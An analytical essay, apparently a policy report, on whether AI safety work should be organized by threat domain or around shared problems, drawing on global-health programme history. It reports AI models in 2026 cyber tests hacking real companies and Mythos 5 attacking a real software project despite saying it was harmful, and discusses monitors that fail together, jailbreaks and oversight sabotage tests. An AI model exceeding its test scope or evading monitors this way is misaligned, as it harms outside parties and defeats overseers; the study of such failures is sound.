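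Sharing also raises the question of who pays. Suppose five laboratories each have 12 units of money, and γ is 0.5. If each builds its own system, each gets 16, as before. If each puts 4 units into one system that serves all five equally well, each gets √20 × 8, or about 36. But each laboratory would be tempted to contribute less and rely on the others. If each gave only what was best for itself, it would give about 1.1 units and get about 25. Morton and colleagues warn of a similar stand-off between health donors. A government can avoid this by paying for the tool and giving it away, as AISI did with Inspect out of a budget of £66 million a year. But free software that everyone relies on can still lack funding, as shared capacity often does. The maintainers of the test collection have sought money on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects.

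### Four developers and one tester

Pooling also lets one mistake affect everyone at once. Several of the cyber incidents of 2026 happened in tests run by the same firm, Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three, all involving Irregular's test environment. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving its model internet access, according to Hadas Gold's CNN article *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Irregular said this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. OpenAI reported a separate incident in August, also in a test Irregular ran. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes on his blog that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies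 in May during another of Irregular's tests.

In OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, by contrast, an agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). It isn't clear that better coordination with an outside tester would have prevented that.

Anthropic gives good reasons for hiring outside testers. They offer more varied scenarios than the company could build alone, and their assessments are independent. But when rival developers hire the same firm, the industry gets less variety than each developer thinks it is buying. One advantage of a shared supplier is that correcting its mistake protects all its customers, but only if somebody notices the mistake. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed until July.

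Anthropic lists several safeguards that might have prevented the incidents or revealed them sooner: checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the tests live, reading the records more thoroughly, and telling the model which systems it could attack. One false belief probably weakened most of these safeguards. Anthropic and Irregular both thought the test machines were offline, so live monitoring would have seemed less urgent. The model had been told the same thing, so it treated real companies as part of the exercise.

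### When two safeguards share a flaw

The same problem makes it hard to judge how much protection a second safeguard adds. Suppose two safeguards each fail against 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both fail against 1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose they have a flaw in common that defeats both in 5% of attacks. Each still fails 10% of the time overall, so in the other 95% of attacks each must fail about 5.3% of the time (0.05 ÷ 0.95). If those remaining failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

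0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%

This is more than five times the first answer, although neither safeguard does any worse when tested alone. The difference also changes what is worth paying for.

| Change to the two flawed safeguards | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3% |
| Remove every weakness except the shared flaw | 5.0% |
| Add a third safeguard with the same flaw | 5.0% |
| Make the shared flaw half as common | 2.8% |
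| Add an independent safeguard that fails 10% of the time | 0.5% |

A developer could spend years improving each safeguard separately and gain almost nothing if the safeguards share a flaw, and there is some reason to expect that they will. Two monitors could fail together if both treat a model's written reasoning as true, as Anthropic's monitor did when Mythos 5 kept describing real systems as a simulation. Two filters might fail together if their developers trained them on examples from the same model. A second safeguard is much more valuable if it uses different evidence, such as only the model's actions, or if people with different data and assumptions built it. Building such a safeguard will usually cost more than adapting the first one, but it is worth the extra expense.

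Developers can check whether two safeguards share a flaw without knowing what the flaw is. They can collect the attacks that got past the first safeguard and try them on the second. If the safeguards are independent, the second should stop about 90% of them. In the example with the shared flaw, it would stop only about 47%.

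## Where the comparison with health fails

Anyone who wants to organize AI safety on the model of global health is relying on an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. In health, separate programmes got quick results when they had a tool that worked, but countries needed general services to keep those results and to treat people with several illnesses.
2. The reasons lay in the work itself: how neglected the problems were, whether they shared causes, whether anyone could measure results, and how much effort the programmes duplicated.
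3. AI safety work is similar in these respects.
4. AI safety does not differ from health in any other way that would change the outcome.
5. So AI safety should mix domain and shared work in roughly the way that health programmes have learned to.

The health evidence gives the first two premises only modest support, since few studies isolated the effect of organization. AI safety does resemble health in having neglected threats, some shared causes and many duplicated tools. The claim that no other difference matters is much harder to defend. At least seven differences seem important, some favoring organization by threat domain and others favoring organization around shared core problems.

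| How AI differs from health | What the difference favours |
|---|---|
| Nobody has a general solution to alignment | Domain work now |
| A few hosted models serve every domain | Shared work, with some variety in safeguards |
| Users can alter open-weight models | Domain work, especially outside the model |
| Attackers adapt on purpose | Shared work, and permanent teams |
| Nobody can count the gravest harms | Shared work |
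| Capabilities change within months | Quick domain fixes, and shared methods that outlast a model |
| Some safety work makes models more capable | Work that developers' customers would not pay for |

### Known treatments and research bets

A general clinic is useful because effective treatments already exist for most of the people who walk in. Alignment researchers have no remedy as well proven as rehydration salts. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the science of building trustworthy AI "does not adequately cover some severe risks". Money for alignment research, unlike money for clinics, therefore pays for a search that may not find a treatment.

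The delay matters as much as the risk of failure. Suppose a shared research project takes five years and has a 20% chance of ending the danger in four equally dangerous domains. For the same cost, a domain safeguard removes 60% of the danger in one domain, starting at once. After the research is finished, it removes more danger per year on average (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 of one domain's danger, compared with 0.6). But over T years the research removes 0.8 × (T − 5) and the safeguard 0.6 × T, so the research catches up only after 20 years. With a 40% chance of success, it would catch up after eight. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone who expects the most dangerous period to come soon should want some domain safeguards first.

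Domain safeguards are not proven treatments either. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. But it also found clear progress in safeguards against biological misuse. An expert broke one model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while breaking those of a model released six months later took more than 7 hours and a new method. Requests outside biology were often much easier to get through. The biology comparison covers only two models, but it suggests that concentrated effort in a domain can provide some protection fairly quickly.

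The contrast with health is also easy to exaggerate, because some AI safety problems are mainly about delivering known solutions. For images of child sexual abuse, the Singapore Consensus calls the science "comparatively mature". The main obstacles are getting developers to adopt common standards and building safeguards that users can't remove. The Consensus also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Lessons from clinics apply fairly directly to this kind of work.

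Health needs research too. Gerald Keusch told Dunavan and Rosenthal that only applying current knowledge would probably mean that "in 10 years' time, we are 20 years behind". The lack of a general solution to alignment is a good reason to do domain work now, but it would be an odd reason to stop looking for one.

### One model, many users

A health ministry that adopts a better treatment has to train staff and stock supplies in every clinic. The WHO took about a decade to bring smallpox vaccine up to standard, one laboratory at a time. But an AI developer that hosts its own model can change it once for every user. Few firms make the leading models, partly because, as Bengio and colleagues report, developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

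Cheap delivery also helps domain work, since a new biology filter reaches users as quickly as a repair to the model's disposition, but it helps shared work more. Much of the cost of general health services goes to staff and buildings everywhere, and shared work in AI mostly avoids that cost. A repair that works across domains, once found, should therefore be better value than the health comparison suggests.

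A flaw in a widely used model can also cause trouble in thousands of products at once, whereas a badly run clinic harms its own patients. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn of this risk in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, for cases where many applications depend on a few open-weight models. The risk adds to the case for varied safeguards.

Flaws are harder to fix in open-weight models, because a fix may not reach every copy that has the flaw. A host can update its model for everyone, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the old version and has to hope that people install the new one. Users can also cheaply remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests, or weaken its safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on ordinary, harmless data weakened safeguards. Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops open-weight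 models, helped write the framework, so these criticisms don't come only from competitors of open-weight developers.

A safeguard on hosted models therefore gives defenders time. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that open models were 4 to 8 months behind the leading closed ones, and the Singapore Consensus estimated 3 to 12 months in July 2026. The institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a capability and when attackers can use it. Much of what defenders can do in that time is specific to one threat domain. Screening orders for synthetic DNA may stop a biological attack, but it doesn't protect a hospital's computers, which need software patches. Open weights are therefore a reason to do more domain work, particularly outside the model.

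The push would be stronger if anyone could run the best open models on a laptop. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest ones takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Defenders can also run these models on their own machines to look for weaknesses, without depending on a few closed providers.

### Opponents who adapt

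Unlike smallpox vaccinators, people who build AI safeguards face opponents who deliberately search for weaknesses. Drug resistance is a closer parallel, and it damaged malaria control, but it arises by chance and usually spreads over years. A malaria parasite that survives chloroquine also creates no new problem for a tuberculosis clinic. Someone who finds a way past an AI filter can publish it the same day, and the method may also work on other kinds of request. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that some attacks were succeeding less often, but that sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

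Attackers can also switch to another kind of attack when one is blocked, whereas diseases rarely turn into other diseases when treated. A person who can't get help with a toxin may ask for help with ransomware instead. The biology team would record a success, and the cyber team would have one more attacker. This favours shared work on robustness, since a model that is hard to trick on every subject leaves attackers fewer alternatives.

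Attackers' ability to adapt is also a reason not to run AI safety as a temporary campaign. Countries could stop vaccinating against smallpox once it was eradicated, but a developer that switched off its biology filter after a quiet year would encourage people to try again. The need for permanent programmes usually favours general services in health, but it is a weaker argument for shared work in AI. A domain team can also be permanent, and its members have the knowledge needed to notice when attackers start asking for different things.

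### Harms that nobody can count yet

Walsh and Warren could rank diseases by number of deaths, in a table that Dunavan and Rosenthal describe as a forerunner of the burden-of-disease measures the World Bank published in 1993. Nobody can draw up a similar table for the gravest AI threats. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but for some other risks they have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may choose useless or harmful measures if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

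Even a long record would not help much in judging whether a programme prevents a rare disaster. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a good programme halves that to 0.5%. The chance of no attack in ten years is about 90% without the programme (0.99¹⁰) and 95% with it (0.995¹⁰), so ten years without an attack would be almost no evidence that the programme worked.

This weakens the accountability argument for domain work where the stakes are highest. It also makes choosing a domain partly guesswork, which is a reason to prefer work that would help with several domains. Shared work is no easier to measure, but its value depends less on guessing which disaster will come first. The health comparison works much better for harms that already have identifiable victims, such as fraud and abuse images.

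### Months against decades

Nepal took well over a decade to hand malaria work over to its general health services. AI has changed much faster. In late 2023, the UK AI Security Institute found that models succeeded at fewer than 9% of cyber tasks meant for apprentices. In 2025, it tested the first model that could complete some tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience. By September 2026, OpenAI had a model that it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity.

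The institute estimated in its trends report that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling at least every eight months. At that rate, by the time a team has spent a year building a test, models would be able to handle tasks nearly three times as long as when the team started (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8).

The speed of AI development leaves less time for slow research to produce results, which favours domain safeguards that a team can install now. But domain safeguards and tests also go out of date faster. A secure test environment or a good method for detecting deliberate underperformance may stay useful for several generations of models, although it will also need work. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus on managing AI risks to the pace of change. A funder that fixed its domains and methods for ten years would make much the same mistake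 as the planners of the 1955 malaria campaign, who thought they already knew enough.

### Safety work that makes models more capable

Some shared safety work may make AI more dangerous, whereas treating malaria does not normally make malaria stronger. Companies hesitate to use AI agents that are unreliable or easy to hijack. The Singapore Consensus calls these concerns leading bottlenecks to adoption and describes progress on them as "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". People will trust a more reliable agent with more access, and it can finish longer tasks for its users, some of whom will be criminals. A charitable funder also has to worry that developers would have paid for this work anyway, because their customers want it.

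The reply is that much shared work has little commercial value. The Singapore Consensus cites risk evaluations, risk-management standards and some ways of verifying what developers do, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Detecting that a model is hiding its abilities also doesn't make it better at hacking.

The UK AI Security Institute also has some evidence that safety doesn't always improve with capability. Using data from a public competition to attack AI agents, it found that differences in models' capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness (R² = 0.097). Making a model smarter evidently isn't enough to make it robust, so somebody has to work on robustness directly. That work may still add capability, and some safety benchmarks have tracked capability closely. Domain work can have the same problem, since an AI tool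 that finds software flaws for defenders to patch can also find them for attackers.

The objection is therefore fairly strong against spending charitable money on general reliability, but weak against shared work as a whole. A funder can address much of the objection by asking whether a developer's customers would pay for the same result.

### Medical research as a guide

The clinic trials tested ways of delivering treatments already known to work, while many AI safety researchers are still looking for effective methods. Medical research is a closer comparison for what they do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has 27 institutes and centres, most devoted to a disease or a part of the body, and Congress gives each its own budget. About 180 committees judge the scientific merit of grant applications. Each committee covers a scientific topic, such as cell signalling, and reviews work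 on many diseases.

In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) studied what extra NIH money produces. Because money may follow promising science, they looked at applications just above or just below the funding cut-off, where luck plays a large part, rather than simply comparing well-funded areas with others. If more of an area's borderline applications were funded than expected, the area had received a windfall. They then looked for private companies' patents that cited the resulting articles, whatever disease the patents were for.

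An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to about 2.7 more patents. Half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one funded, so counting only patents for the intended disease would have missed about half the benefit.

That doesn't show that general research would have done better. Li, Azoulay and Sampat, in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, examined 365,380 NIH grants from 1980 to 2007. Companies' patents cited research from 35% of the grants that targeted a disease and 30% of the others. When the researchers counted only patents on approved drugs, the two kinds of grant did about equally well. Patents are a rough measure of medical progress, and a patent can cite an article that had little influence on it. Still, neither kind of grant showed an obvious advantage.

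These findings weaken the worry that funding AI safety by threat domain holds back research on shared problems. AISI's study of filtered protein models, for example, is useful to anyone who filters training data. But Azoulay and colleagues measured benefits that spread through published articles. AISI keeps some of its work on dangerous science secret, and AI developers have commercial reasons not to share their methods, so domain research in AI may spill over less than medical research does.

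### Planning for any emergency

Emergency planners have their own version of the argument. All-hazards planning builds a general ability to respond to disasters and adds special measures for threats that need them. Like AI safety, and unlike the work of clinics, it involves preparing for events that are rare or have never happened.

*Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness* (Adini, Goldberg and colleagues, 2012) covers 24 Israeli hospitals. Inspectors scored the hospitals' readiness for mass casualties, chemical emergencies and biological events on 490 items, 239 of which applied to every kind of emergency. Hospitals that were well prepared for one kind tended to be better prepared for the others, with rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.55.

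Drills seemed to carry over from one kind of emergency to another much better than equipment did. Hospitals with good drills for any one kind scored higher on overall readiness for the other two. For equipment, only one of the six comparisons showed a significant link. That makes sense, because staff who have practised calling in colleagues and sorting patients can use those skills in any disaster, while a decontamination shower is not much use after a bombing.

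The study can't show that preparing for one emergency caused readiness for another. Adini and colleagues acknowledge that strong hospital leadership could explain both. If the common items counted towards every score, some of the correlation would also be automatic. The study also measured readiness rather than lives saved. *Measuring healthcare preparedness*, a commentary on the study, calls the evidence for much of health emergency preparedness scant.

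Medical research seems the better guide to alignment, which nobody knows how to solve. Emergency planning is a better guide to containment and incident response, where people know roughly what to do but not what will happen. Emergency planners can still set priorities. *Perennial disaster patterns in Central Europe since 2000* cites the argument against planning by cause, which dates from the early 1990s, and still advises hospitals to prepare especially for extreme temperatures, floods and storms. But those planners can see which disasters are common from decades of records, which AI funders don't have.

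Britain's experience with Covid-19 shows the danger of preparing too narrowly. Hallett (2024), who chaired the official inquiry, concluded in *Module 1 report* that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's only pandemic strategy was a 2011 plan for influenza, which it virtually abandoned when Covid-19 arrived. Hallett thought giving influenza priority was understandable, because it was the biggest predictable threat from any pathogen. The mistake was to leave out almost everything else, even after coronaviruses had caused serious outbreaks in 2002 and 2012. Poor leadership and a confusing set of institutions also contributed to the failure, so a broader plan might have failed too.

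Nigeria's polio programme was just as specific to one disease as Britain's influenza plan, but its contact tracers could switch to Ebola. Britain had no system for testing, tracing and isolating people that it could quickly expand. AISI's cyber tests of July 2026 lacked live monitoring, a similarly general safeguard that would have been useful whether the attacker was a person or a model.

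## Arrangements that combine both

Nigeria's polio programme helped fight Ebola, although no one had planned it that way. Some health planners want to produce such benefits on purpose by using the goals and money of disease programmes to strengthen services that other patients also need. They call this the diagonal approach.

### The diagonal approach

The idea comes from Mexico, where several programmes began with one disease and then widened. *Aumento de la sobrevida en menores de cinco años en México* (Sepúlveda, Bustreo and colleagues, 2007; translated from a 2006 paper) describes how a polio vaccination day in 1985 became vaccination weeks in 1988. From 1993, Mexico held National Health Weeks twice a year, when children got all the standard vaccines, vitamin A, deworming drugs and rehydration salts.

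A measles epidemic sped this up. It killed about 6,000 people in Mexico in 1989 and 1990, mostly malnourished young children in rural areas. A survey then found that only 42% of children aged one to four were fully vaccinated. The government set up a computerized register of nearly 12 million children, and coverage passed 92% within three years.

In Mexico, deaths before the age of five fell from about 64 to 23 per 1,000 births between 1980 and 2005. Sepúlveda and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove their programmes caused this, since sanitation and women's schooling improved in the same years. We can't use Mexico's record to settle that dispute either, because the country used both the rehydration salts that Walsh and Warren favoured and the clean water they had thought too expensive.

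Julio Frenk, Mexico's health minister from 2000 to 2006, gave the diagonal approach a more ambitious meaning. He and Sepúlveda defined it as using "explicit intervention priorities to drive the required improvements into the health system", such as better staffing, drug supply and quality checks. *Tender puentes* (Frenk, 2007) uses deaths in pregnancy and childbirth as its main example. The ministry made these deaths a priority and directed its financial and management reforms at the community and hospital services that prevent them. The death rate fell by 1.8% a year in the 1990s and by 3.9% a year from 2000 to 2005. Frenk acknowledges that other factors may have contributed, and he was describing his own ministry's work.

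Ooms, Van Damme and colleagues (2008) argued in *The 'diagonal' approach to Global Fund financing* that the Global Fund should work this way. They compared well-funded AIDS clinics to "islands of sufficiency in a swamp of insufficiency". Such clinics eventually run out of health workers, because treating everyone in Africa who had AIDS would take the equivalent of 427,500 full-time staff. They therefore wanted the fund to pay for staff, laboratories and supply systems that other patients could also use, and perhaps eventually to become a general health fund. That would have cost about $28 billion a year, when donors had pledged little more than $3 billion.

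They also had a practical reason for keeping the disease label. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) limited what many poor countries could spend. In 29 African countries between 1999 and 2005, it let governments spend an average of only 27 cents of each extra aid dollar on programmes. Money for a named disease project usually fell outside these limits. A donor might therefore have paid for more nurses through an AIDS grant than through a gift to the health budget.

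### Which systems to strengthen

The health economist Mead Over was unconvinced by the diagonal approach. In the Center for Global Development's *Diagonal Health Care* (2008), he discussed a cartoon by Ooms and colleagues that showed health spending as sand piled up in water. A steep pile for one disease soon collapses, so they proposed a wider one. Over asked how wide it should be, since a cone of sand with sides at 30 degrees needs three times as much sand as an equally high one with sides at 45 degrees. Someone who favours horizontal programmes could argue that only a flat pile is stable, with every service equally well funded. Over therefore challenged advocates of the diagonal approach to say which systems they would strengthen and, by implication, which they would leave out.

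The best reply is probably Frenk's list of guaranteed services, which Mexico chose by cost, effectiveness and social acceptability. A government with such a list can work out what staff, equipment and supplies the services need, and leave other improvements for later.

This works only while the list is short. An earlier Mexican programme for poor families had covered 13 health measures, and Frenk's insurance scheme covered more than 250. Almost every part of a health system is needed for at least one of 250 services, so a list that long excludes very little. The Center for Global Development's *Global Health Geometry* (2008) raised the suspicion that Ooms and colleagues saw the diagonal approach mainly as a route to full integration, and called for a good definition of the approach's goals.

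Applying the same test to AI means asking what a domain team could not do without. A cyber team needs a test environment that models can't escape and a reliable way to catch cheating, so a cyber grant could reasonably pay for both. The team doesn't need a way to stop models flattering their users, so diagonal funding would leave that work out, however valuable, and somebody would have to pay for it directly.

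### When a separate programme makes sense

Atun and colleagues generally prefer integrated services but list five circumstances in which a vertical programme may be worth having:

- General services are too weak to deliver something that people urgently need.
- An emergency, such as a flood or a meningitis outbreak, calls for a rapid response.
- A dedicated unit can achieve economies of scale, as with cataract surgery.
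- The people who need help avoid general clinics, as drug users may if they fear the police.
- The service is complex and needs highly skilled staff.

The last of these doesn't always require a separate programme, because many rich countries concentrate specialists inside general hospitals.

Atun and colleagues then offer two options. One is a temporary programme, planned from the start to join general services later and to avoid draining them of staff and managers in the meantime. The other is a permanent programme with formal links to the rest of the system. Its leaders share governance, planning and some money with general services, while its staff work through ordinary clinics, meet regularly with general managers and use shared treatment guidelines.

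For an AI threat, these conditions and options suggest five questions:

1. Is there one bottleneck that a dedicated team could guard?
2. Does the work need specialist or secret knowledge?
3. Is the danger near?
4. Would a shared fix arrive in time? It would also have to reach people who run open-weight models without safeguards, who are the nearest thing in AI to patients who avoid clinics.
5. Who takes over later?

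The answers below are rough, and people could reasonably dispute several of them.

| Threat | One bottleneck? | Specialist or secret knowledge? | Near? | Shared fix in time? | Who takes over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Partly, in materials and laboratory skill | Yes, some of it secret | Uncertain | Mainly for hosted models | Government biosecurity bodies |
| Cyberattack | No | Yes, much of it public | Already here | Probably not | Software makers and cyber agencies |
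| Manipulation | No | Some, little of it secret | Already here, scale unclear | Perhaps | Online platforms and election authorities |
| Loss of control | Containment, in part | Mostly shared knowledge | Early signs in tests | Depends on alignment research | Nobody obvious |
| Automated AI research | Yes, a few developers | Yes, inside those developers | Under way | Uncertain | Nobody obvious |

The case for a separate team is clearest for biological weapons, mainly because the work involves secret knowledge. But the barriers to making these weapons may weaken. In October 2026, AISI published tests of whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will give less protection, and the biology team will depend on decisions about models' general programming ability.

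Cyberattack is urgent, which favours a dedicated team, but such a team has no single point to defend. It also has less time to prepare before open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed ones. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models were about 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, with which AISI has shared work on defence, could plausibly take over advising defenders. It is less clear that a cyber agency should take over testing new models, because that testing increasingly raises questions about alignment.

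Work on manipulation may have to be split between people who can change the model and people who know what to change. AISI's human influence team found that the way users phrase their messages affects how much a model flatters them. A general training team could perhaps fix that. But someone has to judge when persuasion becomes manipulation, and the line may differ between an election and a conversation about someone's health. The AISI team's test of whether AI systems admit to being AI covers five languages, in speech and text, which gives some idea of how much variety a single fix would have to handle.

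Containment is less of a bottleneck for loss of control than it looks, because useful agents need access to outside systems and a containment team can't guard every route. AISI has built a benchmark for whether agents can break out of their test environments, but Mythos 5 didn't have to break out in July 2026 because AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Loss of control may still need a dedicated team, if only because there is no outside body to hand the problem to.

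Automated AI research happens mostly inside a few companies, so a small team with access to them could monitor a large share of it. AISI has tested models as research assistants in a simulated laboratory, where they had chances to weaken safeguards or introduce subtle bugs into the tools meant to oversee them. Faster research leaves less time to develop a shared fix, but it could also produce one sooner if the models doing the research don't sabotage it.

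One answer can outweigh the rest, so adding them up would be a mistake. An institution may have to keep a separate biology team because some knowledge is secret, even if every other answer favours shared work. It could still give that team a shared test environment.

### Three workable designs

**Domain teams set requirements for shared teams.** Biologists would write down which questions a filter has to block and how many harmless ones it may refuse, and a shared safeguards team would build it. The cyber team would set the requirements for its own filter in the same way. AISI has a shared safeguards team, which is one part of such an arrangement. The institute has also released general tools such as Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an agent did, and optstop, which stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough.

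The main cost is waiting. In the simplest model of a queue, a job waits on average for

u / (1 − u)

times the length of a typical job, where u is the share of time the team is busy. A team that is busy 70% of the time keeps people waiting for about 2.3 job lengths, and one that is busy 90% of the time for 9. A shared team therefore needs some slack, which looks wasteful in a budget. It also needs someone with the authority to decide whether the biologists or the cyber experts go first.

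**Domain teams pay a fixed share of their budgets into a common fund.** Suppose four teams have £10 million, £6 million, £3 million and £1 million. A 15% levy would raise £3 million for secure testing and other shared capacity. The right rate depends on how much shared spending multiplies the value of domain work, as in the health donors' model. With a levy, shared work doesn't depend on teams volunteering money. Frenk describes a separate fund in Mexico that similarly protected prevention and community health. Patients ask for treatment but seldom for prevention, so clinics might otherwise have spent the money on treatment.

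A levy would make shared capacity depend on team budgets, which may change for unrelated reasons. If the largest team's budget halved, the shared fund would lose £750,000, a quarter of its income, but the secure environment would cost about as much to run as before. A guaranteed minimum would reduce this risk. The smallest team might also pay £150,000 for an environment it hardly uses.

Domain teams might also try to keep the levy by calling their own tools "shared". The Global Fund had a related problem. Its money for health systems was usually part of disease proposals, and *Role of the Global Fund in national HIV/AIDS response in Myanmar* cites studies in which its early grants often created processes that duplicated existing ones. Results usually improved as programmes grew. It would be safer for someone outside the domain teams to spend the levy. AISI's Alignment Project avoids the problem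 by raising money for shared research directly. By February 2026 it had £27 million from a coalition of partners and had chosen its first 60 projects. But it depends on partners who want to fund alignment, while a levy would also collect from people who care only about cyberattacks.

**An alignment team reviews domain incidents.** After AISI's cyber tests of July 2026, its security staff dealt with the immediate failure, and alignment researchers then investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project.

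In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took a summary of Mythos 5's work from just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue in a simulation. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. But it still attacked in every trial, even with all 16. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

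Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked when they said that doing so would harm real people. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on how the question was worded, and the researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it too often recognized the simulation. Still, a cyber team that only repaired its network would probably have missed this result, and it is useful well beyond cybersecurity. A fraud or biology team that only asks a model whether an action is harmful may learn little about what the model will do in the middle of a long task.

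Such a review takes a lot of work. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. AISI and Anthropic had to agree on terms that let a few researchers at each read the full records and a larger group read redacted ones. A similar arrangement might also suit secret biological work. AISI published the results twelve weeks after the incident. Anthropic did its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and METR was to review the case as well. For a separate review of its own incidents, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million records.

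An institution can't do all this for every minor fault, so it needs a rule for which incidents qualify. It also shouldn't wait for an explanation of an incident before making its tests safer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

A developer can run a quicker review before anything goes wrong. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting more of its staff use the model as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. A one-day check takes little effort, but it can't reveal much about tasks that run for longer than a day.

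The three designs can be combined. An institution could fund a shared team with a levy and have an alignment team review the worst incidents. A small institution should probably start with the reviews, because they don't require it to reorganize its staff.

### Why separate teams resist merger

Separate programmes tend to give people reasons to keep them separate. Atun and colleagues observe that staff who have worked in specialized institutions find it hard to return to general ones. Such programmes often have protected budgets and report directly to the health ministry. In eastern Europe, opponents of integrated services called them "foreign" and "naïve, idealistic and unachievable". Sometimes reform became possible only after a war, an economic crisis or a change of government.

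Outsiders may also get used to a separate programme, and a government has little reason to take over something that a donor already pays for. The Center for Global Development notes that Ghana at first left family planning out of its national health insurance because people could get it through other channels.

The same could happen in AI. After five years, a biology team might have its own budget, security clearances, software and published thresholds, and a director whose standing depends on them. Developers might come to rely on the team's tests and stop building their own.

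But people sometimes resist a merger for reasons other than protecting their jobs. Ooms and colleagues cite an account of how Zambia's tuberculosis programme suffered when the country moved it quickly into general services. Halfdan Mahler, who later led the WHO and championed primary care, had warned in 1966 that integration needs "maximum involvement of all specialized personnel". Similarly, a biologist who objects that a general team will miss dangerous experiments may be right.

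The best time to guard against resistance is before the team exists, because nobody yet has a position to defend. Its founders can set a date for outsiders to review whether it should stay separate, and name the body that would take over if not. They can employ its staff through the wider institution, on the same pay as everyone else, and move some of them between teams every few years. They can also require common software and record formats, and keep part of the budget available to reallocate. But good researchers may avoid a team that might close in three years, and rotation takes people away just as they have become experts.

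If a merger goes ahead, one review cited by Atun and colleagues recommends checking that the general service has the capacity before joining daily work and administration at the same time. Otherwise staff can end up with two sets of managers and forms. Someone should also keep measuring how well the specialist work is done, since malaria control lost attention and money after it moved into primary care. A merged AI team could run known biological cases through its tests every few months and have a biologist check what it missed. If it began to miss more than the old team had, the institution could restore a small specialist group before the remaining biologists left.
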